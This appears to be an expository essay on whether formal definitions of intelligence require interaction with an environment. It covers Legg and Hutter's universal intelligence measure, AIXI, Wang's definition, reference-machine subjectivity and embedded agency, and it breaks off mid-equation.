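# Whether formal definitions of intelligence must involve interaction with an environment

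## What it means for a definition of intelligence to involve an environment

A formal definition of intelligence is a mathematical rule that assigns an intelligence level to any system in some broad class, usually one that includes computer programs. Computer scientists and logicians want such rules because tests built for people work poorly on machines. One of the deeper differences among their proposals is whether the system interacts with an environment. Some definitions score a system by how well it acts in surroundings that respond to it, while others score it by what it knows or predicts, without requiring it to act.

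Two imaginary programs illustrate the difference. The first sits in an empty room, with no camera and nobody to talk to, and prints mathematical theorems forever. Alexander (2019) describes this program in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* and argues that it still has an intelligence level, which depends on what it knows. The second program runs a warehouse. In its first week it sends forklifts down blocked aisles and orders boxes of the wrong size. It changes what it does in response to the results, and after a few months the goods leave on time, though it may not know any theorems. The question is whether one definition of intelligence can cover both programs.

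Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether intelligence must involve an environment. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy informal definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The psychologist L. M. Terman defines intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", which the theorem-printer might well satisfy, while the AI researcher R. R. Gudwin holds that an intelligent system's functioning can't be considered apart from its environment. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) claims that practically all proposed definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual that interacts with something external. That seems too strong. Legg and Hutter fairly object that Terman only shifts the problem to defining "abstract thinking", but although that is a reason to reject his definition, it doesn't show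 that the definition mentions an environment. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six candidates, including reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment and predictive ability, and finds that there is still no widely accepted definition.

### Agents, environments and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. An *agent* is the system whose intelligence someone wants to define or measure, and its *environment* is whatever it interacts with. The agent sends *actions* to the environment, which sends back an *observation*, what the agent perceives of its situation, and a *reward*, a number that indicates how good that situation is. For the warehouse program, an action might be "send forklift 4 to aisle 12", the observation might be a stock count, and the reward might be the share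 of orders that left on time.

Agent and environment take turns, and the turns pile up into a history, which Legg and Hutter write as

$$o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 o_3 r_3 a_3 \ldots$$

with $o$ for observations, $r$ for rewards and $a$ for actions. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history; *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines it as a function from a history of actions and perceptions to the choice of the next action. (If the agent behaves partly at random, the policy gives a probability for each action instead.) The environment has the same form seen from the other side: for every history, it gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Nothing here describes how the agent works inside. Two machines with the same policy are, for this purpose, the same agent.

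Legg and Hutter include a reward because a general definition can't assume that the agent understands instructions. They borrow the method from dog trainers, who can't explain a trick to a dog and give it treats instead. They admit that the method has a drawback, since it mixes the ability to solve a task with the ability to find out what the task is.

A guessing game illustrates interaction with an environment. In each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two 50-cent coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is both coins, or one dollar, for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

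In this game the guess affects only the payout, never how the coins fall, so the action has very little effect on the environment. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) set a stricter condition, that an autonomous agent must act on its environment in a way that affects what it senses later. A thermostat meets this condition because it switches on the heating and then senses a warmer room, but a payroll program doesn't, since the cheques it prints normally don't affect its later input. They point out that without some such condition, any input would count as sensing and any output as acting, so every program would be an agent.

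A similar warning applies to definitions of intelligence. If any input and output make an environment, nearly every definition involves one and the question becomes trivial. The useful notion is *interaction*, meaning a loop in which the agent's actions affect what it observes next. The word "agent" can stay broad. Alexander calls his theorem-printers agents too, although they would fail Franklin and Graesser's test.

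### One button and one lamp

Suppose a room contains a lamp and a button that switches it on and off. A system can relate to them in three ways.

A *closed system* receives nothing from outside after it starts. If the system is in a sealed box in the room, the lamp can flash without any effect on it. The system can work things out only from what it had at the start. It may still print output for people outside to read, as long as nothing comes back in.

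A *passive observer* receives data but cannot affect which data it receives. Suppose it watches the lamp while a caretaker works the button. The observer sees on, on, off, on, on, off, and it can forecast the next state. In *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, Hutter writes, "Prediction means guessing the future, but not influencing it." In his formula for this case, $\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the probability $\mu$ of the next symbol $x_t$ depends only on the earlier symbols.

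An *interacting agent* sees the lamp and can press the button. Hutter's formula becomes $\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t}\, y_{1:t})$, where $y_{1:t}$ is the agent's actions so far. The agent can bring about the state that earns the reward, which forecasting alone cannot do. It can also experiment by pressing the button twice quickly to see what happens, whereas the passive observer finds out only if the caretaker happens to do the same. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* makes the same distinction. It counts sequence prediction and classification as passive problems because the system's output does not influence the environment. Game playing and optimisation are active problems, and the paper holds that they do not reduce to prediction.

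The boundaries are less sharp than they appear in the lamp example. Hutter describes a halfway case in which a forecaster's loss depends on both the forecast and the outcome, but the forecast does not affect the outcome. The coin game is an example. A system can also change category. The warehouse program becomes a closed system if someone cuts its network cable and leaves it running.

Mathematically, the third case also contains the other two. If the button is disconnected, the interacting agent becomes a passive observer. If the lamp and the reward never change, it is in effect closed. So anyone who insists on an environment can supply one for the theorem-printer, and Alexander does so himself when he describes his agent as a system in "a particularly bleak environment". But the two kinds of definition still differ. In a room where the reward is the same whatever the agent does, every policy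 earns the same total, so a score based only on what happens in that room cannot distinguish the theorem-printer from a program that prints nothing. A definition involves an environment, in the sense that matters for the dispute, when the score depends on how surroundings respond to what the system does.

### What makes a definition formal

Dictionary definitions of intelligence use words that are about as unclear as "intelligence" itself. Chen quotes the Cambridge Dictionary's "the ability to understand and learn well" and objects that scientists have no settled definition of understanding, and that "learn well" can mean different things for a person and a machine. A formal definition replaces such words with mathematical objects. Two people who apply it correctly to the same system must get the same answer, so the result doesn't depend on a panel's opinion. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A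 Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, count this as an advantage over the Turing test, in which human judges decide whether a machine passes for a person.

A formal definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random infinite sequence exactly, as one with no significant regularity, although no finite set of checks can prove that a given sequence is random. Legg and Hutter defend their own definition by this comparison, since nobody can calculate its exact values either. (Nor does exactness guarantee that the thing defined deserves the name "intelligence". That turns on whether the author has merely stipulated a meaning for the word or has explicated the old one, which means making it exact while keeping it close enough to do its work.)

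Both kinds of definition use the theory of computation, whose basic object is the *Turing machine*. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite list of instructions and an endless tape, on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. A function is *computable* if some Turing machine, given any input, eventually stops with the right output on its tape. Real computers have finite memory, so the idealisation overstates what they can do. A proof that no Turing machine can compute some function therefore rules out every computer that anyone could ever build, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* observes. Turing's thesis is the further claim that Turing machines can compute whatever any mechanical step-by-step procedure can. Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*, explains that the wider significance of the mathematics depends on this thesis.

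The other tool is *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K(x)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on a chosen reference machine. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a program that prints 0 a million times needs at most a few hundred bits in most programming languages. A record of a million coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly has no short program. The best anyone can do is include the whole record in the program, which takes about a million bits. This is because there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-20}$ programs that are more than 20 bits shorter than $n$, so fewer than one string in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits. Changing the reference machine changes $K(x)$ by no more than a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. The drawback is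 that $K$ is not computable, meaning that no single program can return the complexity of every string.

The record of a million coin tosses is complex, but the environment that produces it is simple, because "heads or tails, each with probability one half, every time" describes it completely. Legg and Hutter measure the complexity of that description. Their *universal intelligence measure* adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments and gives the simpler ones more weight. A formal definition can also leave out the environment, as Alexander's does, though it uses the same theory of computation. His agents are "mechanical", which means that a Turing machine can list everything they know, and his *ordinal measure* ranks them by which ordinals (numbers that extend counting past the infinite) they know how to name.

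### Becoming intelligent, showing it, and being it

People who argue about whether intelligence needs an environment are often answering different questions. One is whether a system needs an environment to *become* intelligent. This question is about causes, and the answer could differ between children and machines. The answer also settles little about how to define intelligence, as Alexander's thought experiment shows. He imagines an agent that has lived in the world and learned from a mathematics professor that a certain infinite ordinal exists. An experimenter orders it to utter every fact it knows in a given formal language, then severs its senses. The agent needed the professor to learn about the ordinal, but Alexander still gives it an intelligence level once it is a closed system. The claim that intelligence requires a body, which Chen attributes to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus,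 could be about how minds develop or about what intelligence is, and the two readings need different arguments.

Another question is whether a system needs an environment to *show* its intelligence. Legg and Hutter remark that the intelligence of an agent with no objective, or no desire to affect its surroundings, would be "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence". But they allow that such an agent could perhaps be intelligent "in an abstract sense", and say only that the concrete kind of intelligence is the kind that interests them. Their remark therefore can't establish that the word "intelligence" is meaningless without an environment. For that, they would also need to argue that a property nobody can observe isn't a property at all, and they don't. Showing intelligence also doesn't always require two-way interaction, since the theorem-printer can push its pages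 out through a slot in the wall and get nothing back.

Formal definitions of intelligence differ on whether the meaning of "intelligent" refers to possible environments, not on where a system happens to be. Consider a mathematician lying awake in the dark, working on a proof. She became intelligent in the world, but until morning she shows nothing to anybody. Almost everyone would say that she is still intelligent, and both sides can agree, though for different reasons. If intelligence is success across environments, she qualifies because of what she would do if she faced them. Legg and Hutter's measure works this way. A policy fixes an action for every possible history, including those that never happen, so even a program locked in an empty room has a score. A program that only prints theorems would presumably score low, since it ignores its input and so cannot adapt to anything. If intelligence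 is knowledge, the mathematician qualifies because of what she knows, regardless of what she would do in other environments.

Whether a definition of intelligence involves an environment matters most for theorems about whether machines can improve on themselves. Alexander proves that if one agent knows another's code, and knows that the other believes only truths, then the first ranks higher on his measure. A machine that designs another would presumably know both things about its product. He concludes that on these assumptions it could not design a machine more intelligent than itself, and he takes this as evidence against a runaway growth of machine intelligence, though not as a refutation of it. A natural objection is that the new machine could learn from the world. Alexander answers that at any given moment it will have made only finitely many observations, which somebody could tell the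 designer. This answer still compares only what the two machines know. The theorem does not apply if intelligence is defined by success in environments, because the proof does not compare how the two machines would act. A designer that knows more mathematics than its product might still be worse at a practical task such as running a warehouse.

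## The view that intelligence is success across environments

If intelligence is success across environments, a formal definition must specify what counts as success, which environments to include and how much each matters. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure does this in a single formula. Critics have mostly attacked particular parts of the formula.

### From ten definitions to one

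Legg and Hutter begin with psychologists' definitions of intelligence. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern-style intelligence test in 1905, put judgement at the centre of intelligence and counted "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances" as part of it. W. F. Dearborn defined it as the capacity to learn or to profit by experience. David Wechsler, who devised a well-known family of IQ tests, included the ability to deal effectively with the environment. In ten such definitions, Legg and Hutter find an individual, something outside the individual, and some kind of success, which implies a goal. Learning and adaptation also recur in the definitions. Someone who knew their surroundings completely would have nothing to learn, so Legg and Hutter infer that intelligence has to work in many environments that the individual can't fully anticipate. In their summary, an agent's intelligence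 is how well it can achieve goals "in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter chose these ten definitions because they saw a similar perspective in them, so some of the agreement comes from the selection. They also discuss definitions that fit less well. In 1921, V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge possessed. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent, and answer that knowledge isn't enough unless the agent can use it for some purpose. They also discuss a statement by 52 experts that lists reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and other abilities. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, whatever they are, which leaves room for machines with abilities that people lack. On this view, though, an ability that never helps an agent reach a goal adds nothing to its intelligence.

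This view counts against calling a machine that prints theorems in an empty room intelligent. Legg and Hutter remark that nobody could observe the intelligence of an agent without a goal. That gives an engineer, who wants to know what a machine will do, a good reason to require a goal, but it doesn't settle the question for someone who only wants to know whether the machine in the room is intelligent.

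### The measure and a small example

In reinforcement learning an agent succeeds by collecting reward, but earning more early may mean earning less later. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. The first quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn and sticks to it. The second explores for 80 turns, earning an average of 0.2 per turn, then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at turn 640 and leads from then on.

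The usual way to keep total reward finite is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor per turn. But the factor also determines how far ahead the agent plans. With a factor of 0.95, it looks only about 20 turns ahead. Every fixed horizon is too short for some task. Five turns, for example, are enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter therefore drop the discount and admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Rewards can then come early or late, depending on the environment.

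Legg and Hutter want the class of environments to be as large as possible, because they think flexibility is central to intelligence. If the rules of chess changed, the former world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while the chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. But Legg and Hutter exclude environments that no computer could simulate, since nobody could use a computer to test an agent in them.

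Infinitely many environments remain. They can't all have the same weight, because the weights would add up to infinity. Here Legg and Hutter appeal to *Occam's razor*, the principle that among hypotheses that fit the data one should prefer the simplest. IQ tests rely on it without saying so. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everybody answers 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. Legg and Hutter want agents that use the razor well to do well on average, so they give simple environments more weight. The result is

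$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments that respect the limit on total reward. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of its shortest description, so the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit. The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (capital upsilon), is the sum of the weighted values. The reference machine accepts only programs that don't begin with another complete program, so the weights add up to at most 1. Every score therefore lies between 0 and 1.

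Suppose only three environments exist. One rewards the action "left", one rewards "right", and one gives rewards at random whatever the agent does. One agent always goes left. The other tries both directions, missing a tenth of the reward in the first two environments as it does so, and then keeps to the one that is rewarded.

| Environment | $K$ | Weight | Value for "always left" | Value for the learner |
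|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards "left" | 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Rewards "right" | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Pays at random | 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first agent, the specialist, scores $\frac{1}{8}\cdot 1 + \frac{1}{8}\cdot 0 + \frac{1}{32}\cdot 0.5 \approx 0.14$. The learner scores $\frac{1}{8}\cdot 0.9 + \frac{1}{8}\cdot 0.9 + \frac{1}{32}\cdot 0.5 \approx 0.24$. Before weighting, the specialist scores 0.1 more than the learner in its own environment but 0.9 less in the other. The random environment adds the same 0.016 to both totals, so it doesn't help distinguish the agents.

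Legg and Hutter go through a similar exercise with more realistic agents. Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among a great many. A simple program that records what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever worked, does better. But it fails in an environment that rewards alternating between "up" and "down", because it doesn't take its own last action into account. A program with a longer memory succeeds there. It may still fail on a playground slide, which requires planning ahead because climbing earns no reward but sliding down on the next turn earns much more than resting at the bottom. Legg and Hutter conclude that $\Upsilon$ puts these agents in the order we would expect. That seems right for these cases, though they mostly argue for the order informally. A longer memory takes more experience to fill, so a program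 with one could do worse in environments where the extra memory is useless.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses the weights in the formula as its initial beliefs about which environment it is in. In the three-environment example, left and right look equally promising at first, so the agent can start with either. If it goes left and gets a reward, it can't be in the environment that rewards "right". The environment that rewards "left" keeps its weight of 1/8, because it was certain to give a reward. If the random environment gives a reward half the time, its weight falls from 1/32 to 1/64. The odds are now eight to one that the agent is in the environment that rewards "left", so it goes left again. If the first move brings no reward, the same calculation gives odds of eight to one for the environment that rewards "right", and the agent changes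 direction.

AIXI makes this calculation over all computable environments, considers every possible future, and picks the action with the highest expected long-term reward. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, explain that AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring. It explores when it expects the information to increase later rewards, and stops once it is certain enough about the environment. They call AIXI optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher weighted average, though others may get more reward in a particular environment, as the agent that always goes left does in its own.

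AIXI ranks highest because of how the measure is defined. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, combine all the environments into one mixture, $\xi$, according to their weights. The intelligence of a policy is then its value in the mixture, $\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = V_\xi^\pi$, and AIXI is by definition the best policy in the mixture. Legg and Hutter also derived $\Upsilon$ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's top rank therefore can't be independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence, but it does show that the measure favors good guessing about unfamiliar environments combined with good planning.

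Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Even if a program could, working through all the possible futures would be infeasible.

### Wang's definition: too little knowledge and too few resources

The computer scientist Pei Wang also defines intelligence by reference to an environment, but he reaches his definition differently. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) first observes that a definition of intelligence influences the direction of research. He then sets four criteria for a good definition: it should stay close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research, and be as simple as possible. These closely resemble the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's criteria for making ordinary concepts exact. After judging the main existing definitions by these criteria, Wang proposes that intelligence is "adaptation with insufficient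 knowledge and resources". In a technical-report version of the paper, he adds that this definition explains many cognitive phenomena and gives the field a sound foundation.

The warehouse program, for example, has no information about which aisles will be blocked tomorrow, and it can't check every possible route before the first lorry arrives. It has to act anyway and change its methods when they fail. A program that applies a known method to a fixed problem, with all the time it needs, wouldn't qualify as intelligent on this definition, even if the problem were very hard.

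Wang agrees with Legg and Hutter that an intelligent system has to adapt to an environment it doesn't fully know, but they disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should mention limited resources. Legg and Hutter quote an earlier version of Wang's definition alongside others that mention limited time or computing power, and they call such additions "either superfluous, or wrong". If the limits are an unavoidable part of reality, they say, there is no need to mention them. If a new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the extraordinarily powerful machines that resulted were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

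Legg and Hutter treat scarce resources as a background fact, whereas Wang defines intelligence as coping with them. Suppose two warehouse programs have the same policy, but one takes a second to choose each move and the other takes a year. They get the same score on Legg and Hutter's measure, $\Upsilon$, because the environment in the formal model waits for the agent's turn, which real lorries don't do. A defender of $\Upsilon$ could reply that the environment should include a clock and count a late answer as "do nothing". The slow program would then have a different policy and a lower score.

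This reply addresses deadlines but not AIXI, which starts with insufficient knowledge but has unlimited computation. Legg and Hutter consider AIXI the most intelligent agent possible, while on a literal reading of Wang's definition it isn't intelligent at all. The rat example doesn't quite answer Wang's point either, because he can agree that using fewer resources doesn't make a system more intelligent and still hold that a system with no shortage of resources doesn't need intelligence.

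Wang's definition, as worded, also gives no score. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to his paper, suggests that success at tasks could play a slightly larger part in the definition. That would match how people talk about intelligence in animals and human experts, and would bring the definition closer to Legg and Hutter's.

### The choice of reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on a choice of reference machine. A difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a long string, but it can matter a great deal in $\Upsilon$, because each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose that on another reference machine the environment that rewards "left" has a complexity of 1 and the one that rewards "right" has a complexity of 6, while the random one stays at 5. The agent that always goes left now scores about 0.52 and the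 learner about 0.48, which reverses their order.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could alter agents' relative intelligence. They suggested using only simple reference machines, and expected the choice among them to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. In 2015, Leike and Hutter showed that the difference can be large.

Their main construction works like this. Take any computable policy, for example "do nothing". Now imagine an environment that behaves just like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows this policy, and that pays nothing forever once the agent departs from it. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight. In symbols, the new mixture is

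$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi,$$

where $\nu$ is the threatening environment and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. An AIXI that uses $\xi'$ expects less than $\varepsilon$ if it disobeys. So it obeys whenever it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from the policy. It also never finds out whether the threat is real, because an obedient agent sees exactly the same things in $\nu$ as in $\xi$. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. It can make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, although random guessing would get half of them right.

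An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original $\Upsilon$. If we instead keep AIXI unchanged, we can choose a reference machine for the measure on which AIXI scores almost 0 and some other agent scores almost 1. And for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Legg and Hutter had also supported their definition with proofs that AIXI is optimal in various senses, but according to Leike and Hutter, each of these results is either trivial or dependent on the reference machine.

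One objection is that the rigged machines are artificial and nobody would choose them. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Requiring that a short program can translate between it and some standard machine could still admit the dogmatic machine, which needs only about 10 extra bits to run the original machine's programs if $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand. The translation in the other direction is also fairly short when the policy is simple. Somebody would also have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by looking for a stable average over all machines, weighted by how easily they simulate one another, and found that no such average exists.

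The theorems show that terrible reference machines exist, but not that a sensible person would pick one. Two agents as far apart in ability as AIXI and a random agent would probably rank in the same order under most reasonable choices of machine. When agents are closer in ability, their scores mean little unless we also know which machine was used.

Leike and Hutter trace the problem in AIXI to a lack of exploration, since an agent that rarely tries anything new never corrects its initial assumptions. Other theorists have designed agents that explore more and do well in the long run whichever machine they start from. One such agent, BayesExp, has to take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. More exploration also does not make the score independent of the machine.

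### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome relating intelligence to how well an agent decides in a wide range of environments, but they reject the appeal to Occam's razor. People differ enormously in what they call simple, they say, and nobody has given a serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Scientists find simplicity and complexity together, as when simple elementary particles combine to form galaxies. Machine learning theory includes arguments for simplicity, but the one Dominitz and Manski cite supports it as a means to good predictions and doesn't depend on the truth being simple.

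Fixing a reference machine answers the complaint about vagueness fairly well, because $K$ then defines "simple" exactly. The complaint then becomes one about the choice of machine. Dominitz and Manski also ask why a scientist should pick a single hypothesis when several fit the evidence. That is a fair question for the economist Milton Friedman, whom they quote, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, which keeps every hypothesis that fits and gives some more weight than others.

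The complaint that simple environments may not be more likely is harder to answer, but perhaps Legg and Hutter don't need them to be. In one of their examples, a man points to a row of $10 notes one by one and asks "Yes or no?" Whoever answers "yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player would say "yes", but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A dim player who says "no" survives by luck. Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence means choosing what is likely to succeed given what one knows, and that when experience gives no guidance one has to rely on good assumptions. On this reading, Occam's razor belongs in the definition because people regard using it as intelligent. I think this is the better defence, but it supports only a general preference for simplicity, not the specific rule that each extra bit should halve an environment's weight.

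Some actions can be ruled out without using weights. Dominitz and Manski recommend that a decision maker first discard any action that is *dominated*, meaning that some other action does at least as well in every possible environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that no policy is dominated across all computable environments, so this step discards nothing, not even the policy of doing nothing. Whenever a rival policy departs from a given one, there is a computable environment that rewards the given policy forever from that moment and gives the rival nothing. A definition with such a wide class of environments therefore needs some further way to compare policies, and Dominitz and Manski hold that there is no uniquely best way to choose among undominated options.

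Any weighting must favour some environments over others, because there are infinitely many environments and the weights must have a finite sum. All but finitely many therefore get very little weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which studies ways to compare agents without Legg and Hutter's measure, points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet $\Upsilon$ depends almost completely on the others. A realistic warehouse, with its staff, suppliers and weather, presumably takes far more than 100 bits to describe. Success in simple environments isn't trivial, since short programs can behave in intricate ways, but $\Upsilon$ may barely reflect performance on the tasks that people care about most. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well a human would score. Because much of the brain specialises in human senses, they wonder whether people would score much higher than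 some machine learning algorithms.

The same paper expresses doubt that anyone will prove interesting general theorems about $\Upsilon$. It argues that such a theorem would have to either rely on the specific choices in the definition, which is unlikely, or hold regardless of them, in which case it would surely be weak.

### Unlimited computation

Since $K$ isn't computable, neither is the score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable". Roughly, a tester who keeps calculating gets closer and closer to the true value but can't tell how close. The paper is a first investigation of whether the measure could still serve as a practical test.

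A test of this kind would run an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and weight the results by complexity. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing $K$ with a computable measure that counts running time as well as program length, such as the computer scientist Leonid Levin's. This also has some intuitive appeal, since we wouldn't normally call a process simple if its short program took an enormous time to run. But the change only limits computation in the environments. The agent can still use unlimited computation, so Wang's objection remains.

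Leike and Hutter prove that for any score a policy achieves, some computable policy gets as close to it as we like, even if the original policy isn't computable. The computable policy can be a finite table of the original policy's actions up to some turn, after which so little reward is left that later actions barely affect the score. Some finite table therefore scores almost as high as AIXI, though it would be extremely large and nobody has a general method for finding it.

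The philosopher Ned Block used a similar machine to argue against the Turing test. His machine holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic list, and he argued that it has no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that their definition counts such a table as intelligent. If a machine can solve a huge range of problems, they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or a table. Their position is consistent, and it suits somebody who wants to know what a machine can do. But a reader who shares Block's intuition has a reason to put resource limits back into the definition, since only a machine with practically unlimited storage could rely on such a table.

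### Real numbers as the scale

Alexander and Pedersen object to the use of real numbers for rewards. Real numbers have the *Archimedean property*, which means that if we add up enough copies of any positive number, however small, we eventually pass any other number. Suppose that an agent can win two kinds of prize, and that one gold prize is worth more than any number of silver ones. If each gold prize gives a reward of 1 and each silver prize gives 0.001, then 1,001 silver prizes give a larger total reward than one gold prize. Making the silver reward smaller only increases the number of silver prizes needed to exceed the gold one.

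In this example, the environment can preserve the ranking by giving a reward of a half for the first silver prize, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third and so on, so that the silver prizes never add up to 1. (All the rewards would have to be scaled down to respect Legg and Hutter's limit.) But if gold and silver both come in continuously varying amounts, and any extra gold outweighs any amount of silver, then no real-valued scale preserves the ranking.

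If one agent could be infinitely more intelligent than another, it could still score higher on a scale from 0 to 1, but the distance between the two scores wouldn't express the difference. Real numbers are enough for any ranking with countably many levels, though the ordinals in Alexander's measure may seem better suited to expressing infinite differences because they go beyond every finite number. The limitation therefore has more force against reading the differences between scores as amounts of intelligence than against using the scores to rank agents. Legg and Hutter wanted a single number so that they could compare agents directly, and for many purposes a ranking would be enough.

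### The measure in 2026

Researchers still use the measure, mostly as a theoretical reference point. Genewein and colleagues use it to describe a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI, which they treat as the endpoint. They define superintelligence as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. They don't calculate any scores, and they say they don't use the measure literally. They rely only on the ideas that intelligence comes in degrees and that testing it more fully means testing on wider classes of tasks.

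They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison with a trained language model would give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a more specialised system might outperform AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI would be sure to overtake it only once the set was broad enough.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss some of the older objections. They concede that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong thing to measure if we want AI systems that are useful in this one. One could count only the tasks that interest people, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. They treat the choice of reference machine as a less serious problem than Leike and Hutter did. They say that many regard the choice as irrelevant in the limit but that it may matter in practice, and they suggest that training on as much varied data as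 possible may solve the problem. Such training could give a real system sensible assumptions about the world, but it wouldn't tell us which machine to use when we calculate $\Upsilon$.

Theorists have also considered other standards of success, and AIXI, the agent with the highest universal intelligence, isn't the best by every reasonable one. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite Legg-Hutter intelligence as one of the uses of AIXI and present another agent, AIQI. While AIXI plans with models of possible environments, AIQI directly predicts how much reward each action will lead to. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that in the long run AIQI comes within a small margin of the best possible performance in every environment of a suitable class, provided that the predictors it considers include the correct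 one. An earlier theorem, which they cite, shows that agents that never act at random, including AIXI, can't do this when the margin is small. $\Upsilon$ counts reward from the first turn, whereas Kim and Lee's standard considers only how well an agent eventually does.

Genewein and colleagues mention another limitation. AIXI considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself isn't computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

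## The view that the agent must be part of the environment

The warehouse program runs on a server in the warehouse, where a forklift can hit the server and a technician can change the program. Some theorists conclude that a definition of intelligence shouldn't start by separating the agent from its environment, because the physical processes that run a real agent are part of the world it acts on. They call such an agent *embedded*.

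Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the idea with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, seeing only the screen and acting only through the controller. He can model every possible game in his head, and nothing in the game can physically alter him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, and she is too small to store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is made of the same material as everything around her and can change herself. AIXI resembles Alexei. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist because its actions adapt to what it observes but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

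### What the separated model leaves out

The separated model can simulate a crash by having the environment ignore the program's actions and give no more reward after the forklift hits the server. But the policy still specifies an action for every later history, so the agent never dies. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) call such agents immortal and warn that an agent may take large risks if it doesn't recognise that something could alter its memory or hardware.

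Changes to an agent's code are harder to imitate in the separated model. The environment responds only to the agent's actions, so it must treat two programs with the same policy alike. The model therefore can't represent a computer virus that attacks one of them and spares the other. AIXI also can't predict, even in principle, that people will update its source code.

The model also puts no limit on the agent's time or memory. Orseau and Ring point out that an agent built exactly to Legg's measure would compute forever and never act.

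It is even unclear what choosing means for Emmy. Alexei can compare what the game would do after each button press, but Emmy's choice is just another fact about her world. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, then the probability of its taking the $5 is zero. Working out what would happen if it took the $5 means calculating

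$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \,\&\, A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

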